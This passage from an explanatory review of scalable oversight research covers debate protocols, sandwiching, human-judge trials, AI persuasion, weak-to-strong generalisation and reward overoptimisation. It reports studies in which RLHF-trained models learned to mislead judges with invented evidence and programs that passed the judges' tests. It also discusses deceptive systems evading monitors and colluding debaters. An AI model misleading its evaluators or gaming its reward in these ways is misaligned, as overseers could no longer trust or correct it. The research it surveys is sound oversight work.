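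The drawback is that someone has to write the whole argument down. A program may recognise a fraud in a second for reasons that would take a billion small steps to explain to a person. A polynomial time limit doesn't rule out arguments that long.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether one adviser can replace the two debaters. It extends the theory of efficient proofs to computations that depend on an outside source of answers, such as a human judge.

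The other reply keeps the step-by-step splitting but changes who has to find the mistake. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
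4. They continue with that claim until they reach one that the labeller can judge.

If neither the prover nor the estimator can find a flaw, the estimator wins. Suppose the prover defends the fraudulent bank message with 1,000 claims and doesn't know which one is false. The estimator gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, which is too low to trust the message. The prover can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong.

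But an estimator could use the same 99.9% against a genuine message whose 1,000 claims are all true. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if there is a stable way to split the argument into claims that it can handle. A split is stable if small changes in the claims' probabilities don't much affect whether the conclusion holds. An argument that needs all 1,000 claims is unstable. One that needs any 900 of them is stable, because 99.9% for each claim leaves the conclusion practically certain.

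The protocol rejects even a true answer if no stable argument supports it. The authors consider this reasonable when the final judge is a person whose judgements are imprecise. Barnes and Christiano had already run into this problem in practice. One of their honest arguments often required the judge to be at least 99% confident about a final step, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

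The estimator's guarantee is broader. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even one who uses an obfuscated argument, and needs only about as much computing power as the prover. The proof first fixes the prover's strategy, then constructs the estimator by playing that strategy against itself. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such an estimator.

The theory is also recent. According to the revised version of July 2026, the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

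Both replies treat the labeller's judgement of a single step as the truth. If he accepts a forged contractor's certificate because it looks right, the honest debater loses at the last step, and the theorems do not rule this out. Debate can reduce a systematic error about whole messages to one about certificates, but someone still has to be able to tell a genuine certificate from a forged one.

### Experts who can only say what is wrong

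Sometimes several people each know part of the answer. Suppose the bank message could have come from the bank itself, a contractor, someone using an employee's hijacked account, or an outside fraudster. The bank's mail team, purchasing department, security staff and fraud desk each know about one of these possibilities. The mail team can say "we didn't send this" without knowing who did.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* how to estimate a system's accuracy from such answers. For each message, a program picks an expert at random and asks whether the message belongs to their category. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

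Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy, and q the share of messages with a "no" on which the system avoids the option that the expert ruled out. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the expert ruled out a different one is (K − 2)/(K − 1). So

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

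A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options this is A = 3q − 2. If experts have ruled out one option for each of 1,000 messages, and a filter picked the ruled-out option 100 times, then q is 0.9 and we can estimate the filter's accuracy at 70% without knowing who sent any of the messages. The estimate makes sense because a filter that is wrong on 300 messages should pick the ruled-out option on about a third of them.

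These labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to get an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

The experts also have to be very reliable. If they wrongly rule out the true sender on 2% of the messages, even a perfect filter gets q = 0.98 and an estimated accuracy of only 94%. The random choice of expert matters just as much. If people could choose which option to rule out, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong one. Any decent filter would avoid that option too, so its estimated accuracy would be close to 100%.

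Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may be biased or unsure, or may have overlapping fields, and point to extensions for such cases. In their experiments, they generated the "not this one" labels from known answers. They tested a small OpenAI model on medical exam questions, using 300 of these labels in each of three runs. The average estimate of its accuracy was 92.67%, and its accuracy on the full answer key was 92.66%. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with more options per question, the averages were also close (77.00% and 77.97%), but the estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. They also used such labels to choose among automatically designed AI workflows, and the chosen ones beat several hand-designed ones.

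If the method works as well with real experts, it weakens premise 5, that nobody has an affordable supply of better labels. It can produce a trustworthy score for the filter even when no single person could label the test. But each question must have a fixed list of options, and each option needs someone who can reliably recognise it.

### Too little time or too little understanding

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper, thinks researchers often misdescribe the problem these methods should solve. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the central case is a large number of actions, each of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it, rather than an action too subtle for anyone to understand.

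The bank message fits this well. The labeller could phone the bank, trace the contractor and settle it in 40 minutes, but he can't do that for every message. In this view, a good critique gets him to the same verdict in five minutes, even if it tells him nothing he couldn't have found out himself.

Shlegeris expects much of the danger from AI to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system's dangerous actions would go undetected if a developer spent the project's whole budget on checking a single action, but very plausible that they would go undetected with the budget actually available for each one. He accepts that this distinction disappears for extremely subtle actions.

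If he is right, developers may do better to collect fewer, more careful labels. With 1,000 hours of work, they could get 12,000 five-minute labels or 1,500 forty-minute ones. Suppose that all mistakes are random and that 5% of the careful labels are wrong. By Angluin and Laird's formula, the careful labels are worth about 1,215 perfect ones. The quick labels are the better choice if 30% of them are wrong, because they are then worth 1,920 perfect ones, but if 40% are wrong they are worth only 480. More quick labels won't help, though, when a forgery fools everyone who spends only five minutes on it.

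One commenter on the post agreed, and described doubly-efficient debate as the purest case of the quantitative problem. People could judge every step, but debate means they don't have to. The commenter added that obfuscated arguments bring back some of the difficulties that more labour can't solve.

### Whether this is safety research

David Krueger, a co-author of the 2018 paper on reward modelling, questions whether people should work on such methods at all. Researchers often justify this work with the example of an AI that runs a company. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he argues that nobody should aim to build such a system, and that developers should train AI for simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge without AI help. In his view, methods for supervising harder tasks then look mostly like research into making AI more capable.

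He does see one use for them. Developers could have people judge a system both with and without AI help, and release it only if they judge it safe both times. A mail provider could likewise deliver the bank message only if the labeller would accept it both with and without the critic's notes.

One commenter replied to Krueger that the danger comes from building systems clever enough to run a company, whether or not anyone gives them the job. If developers train such systems only on results they can observe, the systems may learn to manipulate those results. On this view, people who want to limit the risk should oppose building larger models rather than discourage research on supervising them. Krueger answered that they could do both. Another commenter supported Krueger for a different reason, arguing that companies will want superhuman training methods anyway, so safety researchers should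 work on problems that companies neglect.

Krueger later added that his main objection is a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Developers call a system safe because a safe assistant helped check it, but nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant.

Recursive reward modelling offers a partial answer, because people can judge the first helper's work unaided. Leike also argues that a deceptive system would get away with less if critics and monitors used their full abilities. But a helper can still mislead the labeller on the harder reports, even if it summarises registration records faithfully whenever he checks them.

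Debate relies less on a trustworthy helper, since neither debater has to be honest as long as each gains by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues keep the game strictly competitive because two debaters who were both rewarded for seeming honest could agree on the same lie. But the researchers also expect people to have too little time to judge every debate, so they propose training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and decide most debates. Krueger's objection then applies to that model, because someone has to check that it judges as the human would.

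## Experiments with people judging AI answers, alone and with help

A model that judges exactly as a person would is useful only if people judge well. Several research groups have measured how well people judge by showing them answers from AI systems and counting how many wrong ones they accept, with and without help. The researchers always had correct answers to score against, so somebody could still do these tasks reliably.

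### What happens when training rewards approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly tested whether labels reward answers that fool the labeller. They had people judge language models' work before and after RLHF. In one task, a model read a long passage from the QuALITY test, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic puzzle. Gold labels for the first task came from several people who had read the passages without a time limit, and for the second from about 34 automatic tests per puzzle.

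Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to questions about a passage, with three minutes for each question and the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which outputs came from the model after training.

For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest automatic tests. This imitated the students, who had mostly relied on two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

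| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers themselves became more convincing. In the top row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. As with the spam filters, a judge who is usually wrong will pick the worse of two systems.

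The judges were still careful after the models were trained. The students spent slightly longer on the programs and tried slightly more test cases. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the student's tests and were harder to read. On the passages, the trained models invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less.

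Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. So the imperfect reward caused the problem, and better labels would have fixed it.

This is the kind of evidence missing from item 20 of Yudkowsky's list, because the researchers used an ordinary amount of training. The harm was limited, since the models became more persuasive without becoming much less accurate, but a developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models were improving. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did little better than guessing.

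The experiment made judging hard mostly by limiting the judges' time. Three minutes is too short to read a long passage properly, and the researchers didn't test how much better the judges would have done with an hour. Both models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the reward for programs only simulated human labels.

### Sandwiching: people, a model and experts

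To test whether help makes people better judges, researchers need a task where the model knows more than the judges but somebody else can still check the result. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the results only at the end. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. For example, bank customers could use a chatbot to sort suspicious e-mail notices, and the bank's fraud desk would then grade their work.

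Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They had five minutes for each story and could question a chatbot however they liked.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
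|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together clearly did better than either alone, but the results come from only four people per task. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each group, the best one, because that person had outscored the model without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't happen if they were supervising a model on questions nobody could answer. Even at maximum confidence, the group's weighted vote was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

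Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found a simpler explanation for the gain on exam questions. Participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right than those who exchanged one or none. This suggests that people did well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

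A rough calculation supports this. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guess the others, with one chance in four of being right. They would then score about 57% alone, as they did. If they took the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score

43% + 57% × 0.57 ≈ 75.5%

which is almost exactly what they scored with its help. The same calculation gives only about 72% for the stories, so participants must have added something there. One of them described asking the model for quotations and checking them against the text.

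Accepting the model's answer whenever you don't know is a sensible way to pass an exam, but it doesn't supervise the model. The gain comes from what people know that the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models learn more.

### Critics and debaters

Early trials of AI critics were somewhat encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people judged answers with the help of model-written critiques. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), this line of work found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but they are also better critics. So whether critiques will be enough depends on which ability grows faster. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and colleagues tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, while most later work on assistance did not.

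Leike and his colleagues presented CriticGPT, the bug-finding model he described in his talk, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). As Bridgers and colleagues summarise the results, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it didn't outperform CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off, in which a critic that reports more real flaws also reports more imaginary ones. A person could still help by throwing out the imaginary ones.

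In the first trials of debate with human judges, debate did not help the judges. Parrish and colleagues published two of these trials in 2022. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* reports one, and the other tried two turns with the same result.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported more success. Judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Other judges heard instead from a single adviser, called a consultant, whom the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate after a debate. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, which made the judges less accurate.

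Both parts of this design favour debate. The researchers arranged for a judge who always believes such a consultant to be right only half the time. A real chatbot chooses its own answer and is often right. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge can score 75% by always agreeing with it, and debate is useful only if it does better. Researchers call this tougher comparison open consultancy. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

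Hiding the story from the judge also creates an artificial gap in knowledge. The judge could settle the question by reading the story, and each debater can reveal part of it by quoting. By contrast, someone labelling a forged bank notice can see the whole message but doesn't know how to tell whether it is genuine. Bridgers and colleagues conclude from the trials up to 2023 that debate helps only when debaters know something the judge doesn't.

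A newer trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), comes closer to testing a gap in expertise. People judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. But this compares the judges with their own earlier answers, so an ordinary explanation of the subject might have produced some of that gain.

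Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers say the benefit transfers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 1.0), so it is no real evidence of transfer. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, which is a more useful finding because a developer could train on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

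### Judges who know the AI is usually right

A person who judges a chatbot's answer normally knows what the chatbot answered and expects it to be right. Recchia and colleagues recreated these conditions in two experiments, in which participants knew that the model was correct most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants gave an answer, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read arguments for both options.

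The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. But if they had agreed with the model every time, they would have scored 75%.

According to the published figures, each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. To reach 71% overall, participants must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model had also got right. The model's right answers were three times as common as its wrong ones, so participants lost more by rejecting about 18% of the right answers than they gained by correcting more than a third of the wrong ones.

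In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions will work less well on a model that is consistently wrong, and RLHF had made the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment more consistent.

Participants who saw arguments for both options had no statistically significant advantage overall. They did better on questions where the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Those questions matter most for oversight, because a judge who always agrees with a model that is right 75% of the time also scores 75% but never catches a mistake. If developers train the model on her labels, it learns only to repeat the answers it already gives.

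The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written.

People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, and neither group did better than GPT-4. Part of the problem was the list, because specialists thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

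The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the explanation, including parts irrelevant to the answer. Participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer showed the same effect.

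Someone checking the bank message about the card service could easily make this mistake. Suppose a filter tells him the message is genuine. He looks up the bank's address, customer service hours and card name, and finds that the message has all three right. He is now more confident, although a careful fraudster would have got them right too.

The case for collecting fewer, more careful labels is weaker because people who saw the AI's answer first spent some of the extra time convincing themselves it was right.

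### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warned in April 2025 that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, then compared different kinds of help and let people decide only some of the cases.

Their raters checked facts in 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. More careful human raters supplied the gold labels. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, collects quotations, and decides whether a sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

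The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual people on 75.1%. A majority vote raised the human figure only to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people's votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. The gain is small because the doubtful sentences made up only about 15% of the total:

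0.15 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. The method also needs an AI that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. If it is confidently wrong about a convincing fraud, no person reviews the message.

Next, they tested nine kinds of help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. The table shows how some of these affected individual raters when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong.

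| What the rater saw | Rater correct when the AI was right | Rater correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| All of this, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No significant change | No significant change |

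Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed their accuracy most when it was wrong. Showing raters only the evidence, which left them to reach their own conclusion, was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. A mail provider might likewise show labellers when a website was registered and which server sent the message, but hide the filter's verdict.

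The opposing cases, a simple form of debate, may have had no effect because raters ignored them. They contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

When raters judged the doubtful sentences with evidence to help them and the AI judged the easier ones, their combined accuracy was 91.3%, 2 points higher than when the raters had worked without help. Some of this gain probably came from practice, since the researchers had reopened the task to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round without help, the same pool of raters scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% at first. Combining their judgments of the doubtful sentences with the AI's verdicts on the easier ones then gave 90.3% accuracy.

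In this later round, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made raters significantly worse. So a developer can't test a kind of help once and assume it will keep working as the raters improve.

These results agree with Recchia and colleagues' more than they seem to. In Bridgers and colleagues' experiment too, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone when they judged every sentence. Human judgement improved the final labels only where the researchers could pick out cases that people judged better than the AI did. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, similarly found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, but tended to outperform both when the people alone were better than the AI.

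### Persuasion by sheer volume

Judging is harder if the system is good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current systems are. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are far more capable than the models in the other human trials described here.

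AI shifted people's ratings by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It shifted ratings by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

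The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

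Across different kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment also accepted invented evidence, even though they could check the passage.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. That decline would be of little help to a developer, because labellers usually judge an answer straight after reading it.

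A change of opinion about a policy isn't necessarily a mistake, so these results can't show how often AI would talk a judge into a wrong verdict. They also don't test debate, because nobody argued the other side. But they suggest that limits on length matter. If a debater can make 37 claims in the time it takes a judge to check two, the judge can't rely on her sense of which are false.

### Better help or better judges

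In several of these experiments, differences between people mattered more than the help they received. The two participants Bowman and colleagues excluded scored 84% and 89% without help, more than the average participant scored with the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues also gave their questions to ten people who had web search but no AI. These ten people averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their skill varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

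Practice seems to help too. Bridgers and colleagues' raters improved by more than 7 points between the first and last rounds without help. No kind of help raised overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences by that much. Phishing training helped the hospital employees much less, but they hadn't chosen to spend hours checking messages.

A developer who can check some answers could therefore test candidate judges on those and hire the best to judge the rest. Nobody has shown that the people who do best on checkable questions also do best on questions no expert can answer. Most of these trials used freelancers, students or people recruited online, and Wen and colleagues say they didn't test how more capable judges would change their results.

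The results are harder to apply because the models are old. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself often enough for an alert amateur to notice, and the chatbot in the 2022 sandwiching experiment had no more knowledge than its users on exam questions. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes, but a judge may be less likely to catch each one. The trials don't measure the net effect, because none gave the same judges a series of increasingly capable models on equally difficult questions.

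## Experiments with a weaker model in the human's place

Researchers can test how a judge's ability affects the result by using language models of almost any size, whereas they can't make a human judge slightly more or less capable. Several groups have therefore put a small model in the labeller's place and trained a larger one on its labels, much as the spam researchers trained filters on other filters' verdicts. They use tasks that people can already do, so they can score the result against gold labels, which wouldn't be available to someone overseeing a system that was better than every expert.

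### How much of the gap a student recovers

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues gave weak-to-strong generalisation its name in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). For each task they did three things:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on gold labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
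3. They trained another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They then calculated

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.5. A student that is no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that loses nothing by learning from weak labels scores 1.

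The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | What the model had to do | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Language (22 sets of questions) | Give yes-or-no verdicts on ethics, common sense, the tone of a text and similar matters | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
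| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of ChatGPT's answers a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of model sizes. So the teaching claim does not hold as a general rule for language models, just as it did not for spam filters.

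But reward modelling, the task that matters most for RLHF, had the worst result. If a supervisor agrees with the human raters 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap reaches only 61%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless someone improves it. They also didn't train a chatbot to score highly with the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot could exploit the student's remaining mistakes.

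Of several methods tried for helping the student, the most successful added a training term that makes the student more confident in its own verdicts, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A spam filter trained this way could keep blocking a forged bank email it had recognised, even though users had marked it as good mail. The method relies on the student being right when it is confident, and it made small students slightly worse.

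Training a chain of models, each labelling for a slightly larger one, helped on chess but brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, training the student on the answers, without any verdicts on them, before training it on the labels raised the share of the performance gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. No method worked on all three kinds of task.

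### When the student copies its supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited examples, a student that learned to fit its labels perfectly would copy the supervisor, mistakes included, and recover none of the gap. Real students stop well short of that, but they move towards it. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 points more of the gap on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but Burns and colleagues needed gold labels to find the peak.

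The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 70% of the time, the student must have copied its mistakes on at least 10% of the examples.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. One possible reason is that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to predict. To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues made the mistakes easy to copy. They added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor had labeled the answer correct, and asked the student for its own label. The students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, down from about 20%. With the extra confidence term, they recovered about 5%, down from about 80%.

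In another test, the researchers flipped gold labels at random until they were as inaccurate as a weak supervisor's. The student trained on them became much more accurate than the labels. When the mistakes came from a supervisor that used only some of the features available to the student, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. Labels with the same error rate can therefore lead to very different results, which supports the view that premise 4 is the one to worry about.

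Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for simple linear students. In one example, two supervisors have the same average error, but one leaves the student with twice as much error as the other does, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisor's largest mistakes. A developer can't tell which case applies from unlabelled examples, but can with some clean labels.

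Much of the recent work is about how to stop the copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and language-model experiments that the weak model's quality is one of the main limits on the student, and that developers should avoid training the student for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations researchers have proposed for why students improve on their teachers: training stops early, the student can represent more than its teacher, or the student's training discourages it more strongly from fitting every label. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses the importance of finding out whether the strong model already knows the answer.

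Imitation seems to do more harm when the student learns from text that a weak model writes. According to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a strong student that directly imitates weaker models is held to their level and loses some of its general ability. The paper's alternative is to take two models, one better at the task than the other, and apply the difference between them to the student's own starting model. The student then learns the direction of improvement without copying either model.

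A developer could also avoid wrong labels by training only on examples that people can judge reliably. Burns and colleagues tried this with correctly solved chess puzzles that were easy for human players. The trained models did better on average than untrained ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did about the same or slightly worse. Large models did better in a similar test on language tasks, often performing well after training on easy examples. It isn't clear which result is the better guide to how well a filter trained on clumsy forgeries will recognise good ones.

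### The curve of overoptimisation

Burns and colleagues left out the step in which a chatbot trains against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already studied that step at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people for enough verdicts to draw accurate curves would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in the human's place. Whichever of two answers it scored higher counted as better. They used its verdicts on 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, then optimised a chatbot's answers for a small model's score. At every stage, they could compare this score with the large model's, which they called the gold score.

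They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero if the chatbot still gives every answer with the same probability as before, and it grows as those probabilities change. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on the number of answers:

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the results:

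best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation pulls the score back down. In best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The next table uses the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25. A gold score of 0 is the starting chatbot's average, and 1 is one standard deviation above that.

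| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small model's score rises all the way down the table, roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

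Random errors like those in the earlier bell-curve example would only have made the gold score rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the score fell mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the small model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the chatbot could optimise further before its answers got worse. More labels also helped, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of more labels. Developers therefore can't use their curves to calculate how many more labels they would need to train safely for twice as long.

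The results for RLHF's drift penalty are less encouraging. With the penalty, the chatbot scored higher with the small model at a given distance from its starting point, but its gold score was no better. The penalty worked only by stopping the drift sooner, so the developer still had to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The simulated human's verdicts in this experiment were correct by definition, but overoptimisation still happened because the small reward models learned them imperfectly. Gao and colleagues name the lack of human error as their main limitation, since real people sometimes prefer answers that only appear to be what they want. Wen and colleagues' experiment showed the damage such mistakes can do. A developer who replaced careless labellers with perfect ones would prevent that damage but would still have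 to deal with the reward model's own errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too.

### Training with a few careful labels

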